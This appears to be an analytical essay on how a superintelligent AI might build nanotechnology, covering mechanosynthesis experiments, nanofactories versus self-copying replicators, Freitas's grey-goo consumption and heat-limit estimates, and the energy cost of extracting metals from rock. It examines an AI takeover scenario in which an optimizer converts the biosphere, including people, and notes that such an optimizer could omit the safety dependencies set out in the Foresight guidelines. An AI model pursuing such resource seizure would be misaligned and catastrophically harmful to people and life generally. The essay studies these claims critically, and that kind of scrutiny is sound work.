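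The last step is to get from proteins to stronger materials. Ribosomes make only proteins, but some of those proteins guide calcium and phosphorus into bone, and others make the ingredients of lignin, the tough material in wood. The supplement suggests that specially designed proteins could likewise build smaller and more precise tools, which could then build machines from stronger materials. Drexler proposed this route in 1981, but here an AI would do the engineering.

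The supplement is right about what biology proves. Biology is also faster: according to Works in Progress, a human ribosome joins about two amino acids a second, while a laboratory machine takes two and a half minutes to join one, a difference of about 300 times. But an existence proof covers only the kind of thing that exists. Works in Progress points out that birds proved flight was possible, yet aeroplanes don't fly the way birds do, and machines that flap their wings have never done as well. Ribosomes need amino acids, and algae need particular nutrients. Algae grow slowly across large parts of the ocean because the water contains too little iron, although it contains plenty of other atoms. The best natural example of a self-copying factory therefore doesn't show that such a factory could use whatever atoms are available.

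The step from protein to diamond has drawn the most specific criticism. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the writer bhauth argues that animals have bones of calcium phosphate instead of diamond because of chemistry, not because evolution missed a better option. Calcium and phosphate dissolve in water, so proteins can carry them to where they are needed. Growing diamond requires extremely reactive intermediates, which enzymes can't stabilize. In a reply to a reader, bhauth explained that enzymes often join carbon atoms, but with the help of other chemical groups nearby, and that many such reactions form a temporary double bond. Most carbon atoms in diamond have four carbon neighbours. Once three of those bonds are fixed, the atom can't form a double bond, so the fourth neighbour has to be added through something like a radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron. The reader, who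 had suggested that an enzyme might do this, agreed that it would be very hard.

The Canadian experiments fit this objection fairly well. Their tool, a radical, joined carbon to carbon but needed a vacuum and extreme cold to survive. bhauth had written that such intermediates require large-scale containment, which the vacuum chamber provides. So the experiments count against the claim that mechanical tools can't handle this chemistry, but they don't support the idea that proteins in water could do it. Someone following Drexler's route would still have to explain how machines that work in water could build the first one that works without it.

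bhauth also objects that Yudkowsky confuses the strength of a bond with the strength of a material. Cracks usually decide when a large object breaks. Thin films of diamond, 6 millimetres wide, broke at stresses between 230 and 410 megapascals, and some woods do as well for their weight. Spider silk and cellulose show that evolution can make strong materials when strength pays. All this is a fair correction to the picture of flesh as feeble stuff, but it doesn't damage the case for assemblers much. An assembler's arm has to be stiff more than strong, and diamond is extremely stiff even when it contains flaws.

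A defender of the supplement can also give up diamond. Yudkowsky now prefers to talk about machines with more covalent bonds, the strong kind in which atoms share electrons. That description is too loose to evaluate, since every bacterium is full of covalent bonds, but it is reasonable to hope that a suitable material exists, because far more materials are possible than anyone has examined. Strong bonds are a disadvantage wherever a machine has to let go of something, which is partly why life uses weak forces. Drexler's figures for speed and doubling time also don't carry over to an unspecified material, because they come from his analysis of diamond and no one has done a similar analysis for such a material.

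### Could a superhuman designer skip the laboratory?

Much of this evidence concerns what humans have managed so far. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* predicts that a superintelligence would do better because the task seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and testing need not take very long. The supplement also says such an AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person.

How much that would help depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and an AI does that part s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

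1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If s is 10,000 and thinking is half of the project, the factor is only 2. If thinking is 90 percent of the project, the factor is about 10, and at 99 percent it is about 99. An AI could also shorten the laboratory part by running many experiments at once, but not where each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

The company's papers offer a small test of how far calculation can replace experiment. Whether the original tool would work on bare silicon depended on which of two bonds broke first. The calculated energies were 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts. The gap is smaller than the error of about 0.04 electronvolts that chemists regard as good accuracy, so the calculation couldn't predict the outcome. The team had to try the tool, and the experiment showed why they needed a new one. When they considered replacing the germanium with carbon, the calculated energy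 rose to 5.488 electronvolts. That difference was large enough to trust, and the new tool then worked in all 163 trials.

A better designer would presumably choose more reactions with a wide margin and waste less time on borderline ones. It might also find better approximations. Nobody can solve the exact equations for more than a few atoms, and good approximate calculations can already take days or weeks on a supercomputer. But it couldn't easily calculate facts that nobody has recorded, such as how a worn tip behaves on diamond. Protein prediction became reliable after programs had learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had measured, and mechanosynthesis has no comparable archive.

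People also disagree about why progress has been slow, which affects how well the human record predicts what an AI could do. Drexler told GiveWell that the field had stalled because people didn't agree on whether the technology was feasible or how to proceed, and he and Phoenix thought that a well-funded programme with an agreed plan might succeed within a decade. Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. If Drexler is right, an AI could go much faster than people have by organizing the work properly, even without exceptional insight, whereas if Jones is right, it would have to work through a long series of surprises like the ones at Nottingham. Recent results slightly support Drexler's view, because a company with a definite goal and about sixty authors on a paper did what scattered academic groups had not. But that company took years to place 18 carbon atoms in a pattern, and it had people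 to run the microscopes.

An AI would need that equipment too, or robots able to do the same work. It might need much less laboratory time than human researchers, but the claim that it would need almost none is based on a guess about how hard the remaining problems are. Until it had a working assembler, it would depend on conventional industry for vacuum pumps, silicon wafers and chemicals.

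## Enclosed nanofactories and free-floating replicators

If an AI had working assemblers, how much it still needed mines and chemical plants would depend on what it built with them. A nanofactory stays in one place and runs on prepared chemicals, whereas a free-floating replicator is a microscopic machine that moves about, gathers its own material and energy, and copies itself. People call both nanotechnology, along with much ordinary materials research, but only the replicator would convert whatever it came across.

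### What each machine has to do

A single fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* therefore uses huge numbers of fabricators, each about 200 nanometres wide. Each one makes a block about its own size. Other machinery joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, and repeating this 18 times produces blocks about 5 centimetres across. A factory about a metre wide would make eight of these every few hours. One computer controls a few thousand fabricators, and feedstock, power and cooling come from outside the factory.

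An enclosed nanofactory could make a second factory, or a larger one, but the new factory would not work until a person or another machine connected it to a supply of chemicals and electricity. A free-floating replicator would have to carry its own version of everything the factory gets from outside.

| | Nanofactory | Free-floating replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Purified chemicals, delivered | Whatever it can find |
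| Chemical processing | Mostly done beforehand, elsewhere | On board, for every kind of input |
| Energy | Electricity from outside | Sunlight, or fuel it gathers |
| Instructions | From an external computer | Stored inside |
| Movement | None | Needed to reach new material |
| Growth | Builds a factory that something else must connect | Makes copies that start work on their own |

Chemical processing is probably the hardest of these. A tool that accepts acetylene has to handle only one kind of molecule, but a leaf contains thousands, and a replicator that lived on leaves would have to break down most of them or push them aside. Bacteria manage this only for a limited range of foods.

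### Why Phoenix and Drexler gave up on replicators

Drexler's 1986 book made runaway replicators famous under the name "grey goo". In June 2004 he and Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need such replicators. According to the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), they thought it more practical to put simple robot arms in a large factory, like a present-day assembly line, than to build swarms of complicated free-floating robots. An arm taken out of the factory would be inert, like a light bulb out of its socket.

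A few thousand fabricators in Phoenix's factory can share one computer, while every free-floating replicator needs its own computer, fuel supply and chemical works. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes the same point about medical robots, which can be smaller and simpler if they don't also have to reproduce. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, concluded that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. He added that researchers had begun dropping small self-copying systems from their plans more than ten years earlier.

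Both men conceded that physical law does not forbid such a machine. Phoenix said runaway replication could result only from a "deliberate and difficult engineering process", and he worried more about people using factories to mass-produce weapons that don't replicate.

This is a good argument against accidents, since nobody is likely to produce a machine that forages, digests and navigates by making a mistake with a factory arm. It is weaker against deliberate construction, because the claim about incentives assumes a manufacturer who already has suppliers. An AI without its own factories or suppliers might see a large advantage in a machine that needed neither. The Foresight Institute's guidelines, drawn up in 1999 and 2000, have a similar limitation. They prohibit artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and they suggest making replicators depend on broadcast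 instructions or an artificial "vitamin". These measures would work well for designers who wanted them, but an optimizer designing its own machines could leave them out.

### Freitas's calculation

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to work out how fast replicators could consume the biosphere, which he called ecophagy. He began with the smallest machine he thought could do it, with about 70 million atoms, two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer. He estimated that it could copy itself in about 100 seconds. With nothing else to slow it, the total mass of machines would grow as

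M = M₀ e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine, t the time that has passed and τ the copying time. Freitas put the carbon in living things at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and the first machine at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Growing from one to the other takes about 76 times τ, or a little over two hours. This assumes that every new part starts work before the rest of its machine is finished. If only complete machines can help, the mass doubles every 100 seconds, and the same growth takes three hours.

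Freitas treated these times as a theoretical minimum and looked for things that would lengthen them. One is travel, since replicators drifting on the wind from a single starting point would need about a month to cover the Earth. He didn't consider this a firm limit, because starting in many places at once would shorten the trip.

The supply of elements also limits replicators. The diamondoid designs that Freitas examined are between 4 and 8 percent sulphur by weight, but a human body is only 0.2 percent sulphur. A machine built to the most demanding of these designs might take 41 times as long to copy itself while it collected enough sulphur, which would stretch a copying time of two hours to about three and a half days. A better design might use less sulphur, but any design would run short of some element if it needed elements in different proportions from those in the material it consumed.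 Carbon is only about 23 percent of living matter by weight, and Freitas expected replicators to leave most of the rest behind as lifeless sludge, so even grey goo would not use all the atoms it came across.

A free-floating replicator would also do better on some materials than on others. Freitas considered living things the main target because they supply both carbon and fuel. Ordinary rock contains very little carbon and hardly any usable energy. Its natural radioactivity provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the machines he had in mind need at least 100,000. Replicators made of silicon, aluminium and similar elements might operate on the surface of rocks and run on sunlight. He estimated that they would take at least 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere, by which time they would have converted roughly the top centimetre of the land.

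### The heat limit

The limit that Freitas stressed most is waste heat. Billions of tonnes of machinery making and breaking bonds would warm the planet, and if it became too hot, the remaining organic matter would boil or burn before the replicators could use it. The time this imposes is roughly

t ≈ M × E / P,

where M is the mass of machines to be built, E the waste heat per kilogram and P the extra heat that the Earth can radiate into space at the highest temperature allowed.

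Freitas took E to be 100 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's estimate for methods that make no special effort to save energy. If the surface warms by 19 degrees, P is about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, or about 2,500 times humanity's present energy use. Replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds would reach that limit in under two hours, when they weighed 50 million tonnes, or about a thousandth of a percent of all living matter. After that, heat would limit their growth, and Freitas calculated that converting the remaining living matter would take another seven months. Replicators that kept the warming to 4 degrees, about the level he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately, would need 20 months. He concluded there would be time to detect them and respond.

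Judging by his own numbers, Freitas seems to have overestimated the heat. Drexler's 100 megajoules is for a kilogram of finished product, but Freitas's published times fit only if he multiplied it by the mass of the whole biosphere. Less than a quarter of that mass would become machines, and only half of those would be built in the last doubling, the period his calculation covers. His times imply that the last doubling releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, five times the chemical energy he gives for everything alive. Sunlight could supply more energy, but it wouldn't add much heat, because the Earth absorbs most of it anyway. Counting only the machines built in that doubling shortens his times by a factor of about nine, from seven months to about four weeks and from 20 months to a little over two months.

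In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) criticized the same estimate on other grounds soon after it appeared. He pointed out that the 20-month figure makes sense only if the replicators are avoiding detection, and that people would notice the loss of New York even if the temperature had risen by less than 4 degrees. He also thought 100 megajoules was too high. Freitas's own figure for natural vegetation was 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, so he was assuming nanotechnology less efficient than plants. Finney said that at 10 megajoules, seven months would become about three weeks. If the correction for the mass of machines is also right, the time falls to less than three days.

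Finney also objected that one defence in the paper involves robots that visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, which are far more advanced than the crude replicators they are meant to stop. His objection is even stronger if only an AI has the technology, because Freitas assumed that defenders would have machines as good as the attackers'. Without such machines, a few months' warning might not help much.

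### The claim that Freitas's limit was wrong

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares say Freitas calculated in a paper that tiny machines living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in less than three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". They add in a footnote that Freitas mistakenly thought he had found an upper bound on the speed. They say he assumed that radiation shielding would make up most of each machine's mass, because Drexler had cautiously assumed in *Nanosystems* that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. They consider that assumption false and describe Freitas's result as "more like a middling estimate". They write that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days, but is almost surely not three years.

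This conflates two scenarios that Freitas treated separately. Shielding against ultraviolet light appears only in his calculation for airborne machines, which would take their carbon from the air rather than from living things. The sky darkens after two days. The machines then shade one another, which ends their exponential growth, and using up the rest of the carbon in the air takes another 72 days. The loss of sunlight would badly harm life on the ground, but the machines would not consume that life. The seven-month and 20-month figures, which describe the consumption of the biosphere, don't depend on shielding.

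Even in the airborne scenario, correcting the assumption changes less than the footnote suggests. The shield accounts for about 99 percent of each machine's mass, and without it the sky might darken in about half a day. But Freitas considered a machine that could survive 100 broken bonds, and its radius was only about a quarter smaller than that of a machine that failed after the first. His formula implies that a machine with no shield could have several hundred thousand bonds broken while making a single copy. It would need to repair itself constantly, as living cells do, and the repairs would take time and energy.

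A more basic problem with the scenario is that the machines would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas thought this possible in theory but very difficult. In a second message, Finney called it "pretty questionable", because most sizeable designs at the time needed some heavier atoms. The tools in the Canadian experiments also used heavier atoms (germanium or silicon, as well as iodine).

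Yudkowsky and Soares are nevertheless right that Freitas didn't establish a firm limit, though the waste heat is a better reason for thinking so than the shielding. Their own range also depends on the waste heat. To convert the biosphere in three hours without heating the surface to the boiling point of water, replicators would have to release less than about 3 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram. Drexler thought that a mature technology might release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, but Freitas knew of no design that could. Much less efficient machines could convert the biosphere in a few weeks.

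### What bacteria show

Bacteria are free-floating replicators that already exist, so they provide a check on these numbers. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, estimate how efficiently and how fast any chemical replicator can grow. Their growth yield, the mass of new organism per unit of energy spent, is

Y ≈ (A f / b) × 2mₚ / (mₑ c² α²).

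Here A is the average mass of the organism's atoms in proton masses (about 13), f is the length of a chemical bond divided by the radius of a hydrogen atom (about 3), and b is the number of new bonds the organism must form per atom. The last fraction combines the proton and electron masses with the speed of light c and a constant α that sets the strength of electric forces, and equals about 8 × 10⁻⁷ grams per joule.

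A cell that has to make its own building blocks has a b of about 1 and needs roughly 30 megajoules per kilogram to grow. If its surroundings supply the building blocks, b falls to about 0.1, and the energy needed also falls to about a tenth. Measured values are around 10 megajoules per kilogram, which supports Finney's figure over Freitas's, although they leave out the energy cells lose in extracting usable energy from food. The difference between the two cases also shows the advantage of a nanofactory, which receives its building blocks from outside, over a replicator that has to make them.

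To estimate how fast replication could be, Mehta and Kondev imagine a cell in which every protein-making machine only has to copy itself, which takes about 7,400 bonds formed one after another. The time is very sensitive to each reaction's energy barrier. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, doubling takes about 480 seconds, close to the roughly 600 seconds of the fastest known bacterium. At 0.4 electronvolts, it takes 10 seconds. A machine that pushed molecules together could lower the barrier by force, as the Canadian team's tools do. So the speed of bacteria isn't evidence that a replicator couldn't copy itself in 100 seconds.

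Outside the laboratory, food supply usually limits growth more than chemistry does. The descendants of a gut bacterium doubling every 20 minutes would outweigh everything else alive in a day and a half, but no bacterium has ever sustained that rate for that long. Mehta and Kondev estimate that microbes living on scarce nitrite take about 42 days to double, and that some in the rock beneath the sea floor take between one and 100 years. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that replicators wear out, which also slows growth. A machine that could digest nearly anything would escape many of the shortages that limit bacteria, but nobody has designed the chemistry it would need.

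### Would an optimizer with nanofactories still need mines?

Nanofactories without a supply chain would quickly run out of feedstock. A 1-kilogram factory that copies itself in an hour, like the example in *Nanosystems*, would become 17 million tonnes of factories after 34 hours. The next doubling would take more carbon than all the world's gas wells produce in a day. From then on, the supply of chemicals would limit the factories' growth, however quickly their arms moved.

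The optimizer would therefore still need wells, mines and chemical plants, but not necessarily human workers. Its factories could make drills, pipes, pumps and robots out of carbon. It would probably also need metals that the factories couldn't supply, since many chemical processes depend on catalysts such as nickel or platinum. It could take these from existing plants at first and mine more later. Together, the harvesters, chemical plants, power stations and nanofactories would do everything a free-floating replicator does, but with a separate machine for each job, and none of the machines would have to be microscopic. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, automatic factories left over from a war keep sending out search teams for the last scraps of ore.

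Phoenix and Drexler's argument about efficiency applies to an optimizer as much as to a company. Cutting down a forest with large machines and processing the wood in one place would usually be more efficient than building a chemical plant into each of trillions of tiny machines. Replicators might still be worth building to collect thinly spread resources, such as carbon dioxide in the air, or to get started before the optimizer had any industry of its own. But the first replicator would be much harder to design than the first factory arm.

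Whether an AI would use the atoms in people also depends on the type of machine. An AI that supplied enclosed factories would choose its materials and would have little use for human bodies, which are a poor source of carbon. A free-floating replicator that lived on organic matter would consume whatever it touched, including people. Yudkowsky's sentence, read literally, fits the replicator best.

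## The energy needed to separate elements from mixed matter

Other machines must purify the materials that an enclosed factory uses, so the range of materials an optimizer could use depends partly on how much energy purification takes. The thermodynamic minimum is surprisingly low, but real processes use far more energy. Better technology could remove some causes of this excess but not others.

### The minimum set by mixing

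The minimum energy needed for separation is easiest to see in a mixture of gases. *The Gibbs Paradox* describes a thought experiment by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, in which a piston compresses a mixture of steam and hydrogen until the steam condenses. Removing the water and letting it evaporate again leaves two separate gases. If every step is slow and the temperature stays constant, the net work equals the work of compressing each gas separately from the mixture's volume to its own final volume.

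Suppose the wanted gas makes up a fraction x of the molecules. Its volume then shrinks from V to xV, and compressing one mole of it takes

W = RT ln(1/x),

where R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole. The formula gives the cost of taking a little of a trace substance out of a large mixture. Taking all of it costs one more RT per mole on average, because the mixture gets more dilute as the work goes on. The same minimum applies to dilute substances in liquids and solids, if the cost of breaking chemical bonds is added separately. *Recent Progress in the Engineering of Polymeric Membranes for CO2 Capture* gives the general rule: the minimum work is the difference in Gibbs free energy (roughly, the energy available to do work) between what goes into the process and what comes out.

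A tonne of average continental crust contains about 60 grams of copper. Copper atoms are about three times as heavy as the average atom in rock, so copper's share of the atoms, x, is about 0.00002. The natural logarithm of 1/x is 10.8, and the minimum work is about 27 kilojoules per mole, or 0.4 megajoules per kilogram of copper. Estimates of the crust's copper content differ by about a factor of two, but halving x adds only 0.03 megajoules per kilogram, and dividing it by ten adds only 0.09.

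Industry uses far more energy than the theoretical minimum. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) estimates that producing a kilogram of refined copper took about 69 megajoules in 2010, when the average ore contained 0.7 percent copper. The minimum for separating a kilogram of copper from ore of that grade is 0.24 megajoules, so the real process used almost 300 times as much.

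### Why mines use so much more

Most of the copper in an ore is in small grains of copper minerals, scattered through worthless rock. A mine has to dig up the rock, crush it and grind it finely enough to free the grains. It then stirs the powder into water with chemicals that make the copper minerals stick to air bubbles and float, a process called flotation. Smelting and refining come last. Every step before smelting uses energy in proportion to the mass of rock, however little copper it contains.

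The table shows this in megajoules per kilogram of copper, using figures from the mining company Freeport-McMoRan quoted in *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016).

| Step | 1% copper | 0.5% copper | 0.25% copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 6.3 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| Crushing | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Grinding | 6.4–10.6 | 11.9–21.1 | 23.9–42.2 |
| Flotation, regrinding and waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
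| Smelting and refining | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Total | 33–37 | 49–58 | 80–99 |

Each kilogram of rock takes between 0.16 and 0.2 megajoules at all three grades. Halving the ore grade doubles the rock needed for the same amount of metal, which doubles the energy for everything except smelting and refining. Poor ores often have smaller mineral grains too, which need finer grinding. Another study that Koppelaar and Koppelaar cite also counted the energy for making supplies such as steel grinding balls. In that study, grinding a 1 percent ore to 5 thousandths of a millimetre instead of 75 thousandths raised the total from 72 to 129 megajoules.

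### Breaking chemical bonds

Copper binds oxygen fairly weakly, so splitting copper oxide takes only about 2 megajoules per kilogram of copper. Smelters that process copper sulphide even gain heat from burning the sulphur. Other elements bind oxygen much more tightly. The table uses standard chemical data to give the minimum work for splitting three common oxides at room temperature, and compares it with the work needed to undo the mixing in average crust. Splitting aluminium oxide, for example, takes 1,582 kilojoules per mole. A mole contains 54 grams of aluminium, so this is 29 megajoules per kilogram of aluminium.

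| Element | Oxide | Energy to split one mole of oxide | Bond cost per kg of element | Mixing cost per kg of element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | Fe₂O₃ | 742 kJ | 6.6 MJ | 0.17 MJ |
| Aluminium | Al₂O₃ | 1,582 kJ | 29 MJ | 0.25 MJ |
| Silicon | SiO₂ | 856 kJ | 30 MJ | 0.14 MJ |

Industry's energy use is much closer to the minimum for these elements than for copper. *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion* (Fizaine and Court, 2015) lists production energies of 23 megajoules per kilogram for steel and 212 for aluminium, about 3.5 and 7 times the energy needed to break the chemical bonds.

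The same calculation for a whole kilogram of average crust, counting the nine elements that make up 99 percent of it, gives about 13 megajoules for breaking the oxides and 0.14 for unmixing the elements. Carbon dioxide in the air also takes less energy to collect than to split. At 400 parts per million, collecting it takes at least 1.6 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, while splitting it into carbon and oxygen takes 33. Collecting it is still hard in practice. *Separation and concentration of CO2 from air using a humidity-driven molten-carbonate membrane* notes that separating a dilute substance tends to be slow as well as requiring energy, and that the large volume of absorbing material accounts for most of the capital cost of existing machines.

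No technology can separate bonded elements with less energy than their bonds require, but a designer can sometimes avoid separating them. Quartz and sapphire are oxides of silicon and aluminium, so an AI that built with them would not need to remove the oxygen. It would need to remove the oxygen to make silicon chips or aluminium cables.

### Price, energy and ore grade

In 1959 the American chemical engineer Thomas Sherwood published a graph that compared the prices of materials with their dilution (1 divided by the concentration) in their sources. The points fall roughly on a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Engineers now call such a graph a Sherwood plot.

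Philibert and Arndt put the price of iron at about $300 a tonne, copper at $9 a kilogram and gold at $90 a gram, so a kilogram of gold costs 300,000 times as much as a kilogram of iron. But the values of the metal in a tonne of ore differ by only a factor of three. A tonne of iron ore at 50 percent holds about $150 of iron, a tonne of average copper ore about $50 of copper, and a tonne of ore with one gram of gold $90 of gold. These values are close because producers of all three metals mostly pay to process rock, and the price of the metal has to cover that.

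Dilution predicts price only loosely. *Resource Recovery and the Sherwood Plot* reconstructed the graph and found that dilution accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in the logarithm of price. Some metals cost more than their concentration suggests because they are held by strong chemical bonds, and others cost less because they are by-products of another metal. If the rule held exactly, copper from average rock would cost about $870 a kilogram, roughly 100 times the present price.

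Researchers have also measured how energy use depends on grade. They often fit a power law,

E = C g^(−α),

where E is the energy per kilogram of metal, g the ore grade, and C and α are constants. If all the energy went into handling rock, α would be 1 and halving the grade would double E. Fizaine and Court compared 34 metals and found an α of 0.60, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.78. With that value, halving the grade raises energy use by 52 percent. For copper alone, they took data from an earlier study and got 0.857, which means a rise of 81 percent. The copper figure is the better guide to what happens as a metal's ores get poorer. The comparison of 34 metals also picks up differences in chemistry, since metals such as aluminium have rich ores but strong bonds, and this flattens the curve.

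Koppelaar and Koppelaar found a much steeper rise in company reports from 28 copper operations. They tested seven equations on 191 data points. For mines that grind their ore, the best was

ln E = a + cD + b/g,

where D is the depth of the mine and a, b and c are constants. For a surface mine 300 metres deep, this gives 52 megajoules per kilogram at a grade of 0.5 percent, 95 at 0.4 percent and 255 at 0.3 percent. Handling more rock would explain a rise of only two thirds between the first grade and the last, but the equation gives nearly a fivefold rise. Mines that dissolve the copper out of heaps of ore with acid showed no significant effect of grade at all. Power laws fitted the grinding mines badly. The statistics given by Koppelaar and Koppelaar, in *Ore grade and depth impacts on copper energy inputs*, a supplement to the paper, imply an α of about 1.8 for surface mines and 2.9 for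 underground ones, and in both cases the fit was worse than simply using the average.

Little evidence supports the steep curve for low-grade ore. The curve is based on 37 data points for surface mines, often several years from the same mine, so a few unusual mines could distort it. Bingham Canyon in the United States, which used the most energy, is also 900 metres deep. Philibert and Arndt list the Aitik mine in Sweden, whose ore is only 0.25 percent copper, among the best performers on greenhouse gas emissions, which would be surprising if such ore always took hundreds of megajoules per kilogram.

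Technology has also reduced the energy needed to extract metal from ore of a given grade. Philibert and Arndt report that a kilogram of copper took about 70 megajoules in 1930 from ore with 1.7 percent copper, 53 in 1970 from 1.3 percent ore, and 69 in 2010 from 0.7 percent ore. Without improvements, handling the extra rock would have raised the 1930 figure to as much as 170. Open-pit mines, better machinery and more efficient power stations prevented this. An optimizer that started with today's ores could therefore manage falling grades at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that even doubling or tripling the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would barely slow an automated economy.

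### Skinner's mineralogical barrier

Extrapolating from ore to ordinary rock is unreliable because copper occurs in a different form in each. As the Yale geologist Skinner (1979) explained in *Earth resources*, nine elements make up 99 percent of the crust, mostly as oxides and silicates (minerals built around silicon and oxygen). An atom of a scarce metal can replace a common one in these crystals if its size and charge are similar. Lead replaces potassium in mica, for example, and gallium replaces aluminium so easily that gallium minerals hardly exist. As a rough rule, a metal has to make up about 0.1 percent of a rock before it forms minerals of its own. Skinner estimated that only between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the crust's stock of a scarce metal is in ore minerals.

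Grinding frees a grain of copper sulphide, but freeing single copper atoms from a mica crystal requires breaking down the mica chemically. Skinner called the resulting jump in energy use the mineralogical barrier. Since nobody was extracting copper this way, he based his estimate on a process for extracting aluminium oxide from clay, and assumed that treating a kilogram of biotite, a dark mica that holds much of the copper in common rocks, would take about as much energy. The table converts his results to megajoules per kilogram of copper.

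| Copper in the rock | Copper in sulphide grains | Copper inside biotite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 120 | 850 |
| 0.1% | 580 | 5,700 |
| 0.01% | 5,400 | 56,000 |

At the same grade, extracting copper from biotite takes about seven to ten times as much energy as from sulphide ore. Sulphide ores contain at least about 0.1 percent copper, and common rocks contain less. Extracting copper from rock with 0.01 percent takes about 97 times as much energy as from the poorest sulphide ore. Compared with the 0.7 percent ore that mines were using, that rock takes about 460 times as much energy, and average crust takes about 760 times as much. "Between 100 and 1,000 times" is therefore a fair summary of his figures if the starting point is an ore that someone might mine. *Long-term adequacy of metal resources* (1977), a US Geological Survey summary, likewise warned that most of the metal in the crust may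 be locked in silicates, which would take far more energy to process.

The estimate is a long extrapolation because the clay contained 15.9 percent aluminium, about 50 times the concentration of copper in even the richest biotite that Skinner used for his 0.1 percent rock. He assumed that no waste rock would have to be moved and no copper would be lost, which makes the result too low, but he also attributed all the energy to the copper, which may make it too high. Biotite also contains iron, magnesium and aluminium. An optimizer breaking it down for those metals could get the copper as a by-product, just as copper mines today supply most of the world's selenium and tellurium.

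Skinner also identified lumps of manganese oxide on the deep-sea floor as a partial way around the barrier for copper. They contain up to 1.5 percent copper, trapped much as it is in common rock but far more concentrated. He thought most scarce metals had no such intermediate source. The barrier doesn't affect silicon, iron, aluminium, titanium and magnesium, which are abundant enough to form common minerals of their own. For these, the main obstacle is the strength of their bonds.

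### Vaporizing rock and sorting the atoms

In principle, one process could separate any matter into its elements. A machine could heat rock, for example, until it became a gas of separate atoms, knock an electron off each atom to give it a charge, and send the charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of light atoms more than heavy ones. The Manhattan Project used magnets this way to separate uranium isotopes, although it started with a purified compound rather than rock.

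Pulling an average atom out of rock takes about 6 electronvolts, and removing an electron from it takes between 4 and 14 more, depending on the element. A round figure of 15 electronvolts per atom for both steps is slightly low, because more than half the atoms are oxygen, which takes nearly 14 to ionize. A kilogram of average crust contains about 2.8 × 10²⁵ atoms, so at 15 electronvolts each, freeing and ionizing them all takes about 67 megajoules. That is five times the minimum energy needed to reduce the rock to pure elements and several hundred times what a mine uses per kilogram of copper ore.

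If copper is the only product counted, each kilogram requires about 17 tonnes of rock and 1.1 million megajoules, roughly 16,000 times the energy industry now uses per kilogram. All the energy humanity uses in a year could process about 9 billion tonnes of rock and yield about half a million tonnes of copper, compared with the 23 million tonnes that mines produced in 2023.

The process looks less absurd when the energy is divided among everything in the rock. It would use about 120 megajoules for each kilogram of elements other than oxygen, which is less than industry now uses to make a kilogram of aluminium. Ionizing rock in bulk could therefore be practical for an optimizer that had plenty of energy and could use silicon, aluminium and iron in roughly the proportions found in rock. If it wanted only the copper, nearly all the energy would go into separating elements it had no use for.

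Sorting charged atoms with a magnet is also limited in speed and purity. Each charged atom carries a fixed amount of electricity, so a beam with a current of one ampere would take 52 days to sort a kilogram of rock. In a year it would deliver 0.4 grams of copper. Sorting a tonne a second would take about 4.5 billion amperes, and the charged atoms in a dense beam repel each other, which blurs the separation. The magnet sorts atoms by mass divided by charge, so an iron atom that has lost two electrons lands in the same place as a silicon atom that has lost one. A real machine would also lose a great deal of energy as heat and light.

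Even so, the calculation is useful as an upper limit on the energy needed. Below a grade of about 0.13 percent, Koppelaar and Koppelaar's curve for surface mines rises above the energy needed to ionize the rock. At the grade of average crust, the curve gives about 10⁸⁶ megajoules per kilogram, more than the energy equivalent of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. The curve may fit mines like those in the data, but it can't give the energy required by every possible method of extracting copper.

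Ionizing a 70-kilogram human body to separate its elements would take about 16,000 megajoules, some 25 times the energy released by burning it. Burning also does much of the separation, since the carbon and hydrogen leave as carbon dioxide and water vapour while most of the calcium and phosphorus stays in the ash. The large amount of energy needed to separate scarce metals from rock is therefore no obstacle to using the carbon in living things.

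### What molecular sorting devices would change

*Nanosystems* includes a design for sorting molecules one at a time. A tiny wheel set in a wall has pockets around its rim, shaped to hold one kind of molecule. The pockets pick up these molecules from a liquid on one side of the wall. As the wheel turns, it carries them through, and a rod pushes each one out on the other side. If the wheel turned slowly enough, its energy use could in principle get close to the minimum, RT ln(1/x). Living cells do something similar with proteins that bind particular substances and move them across a membrane.

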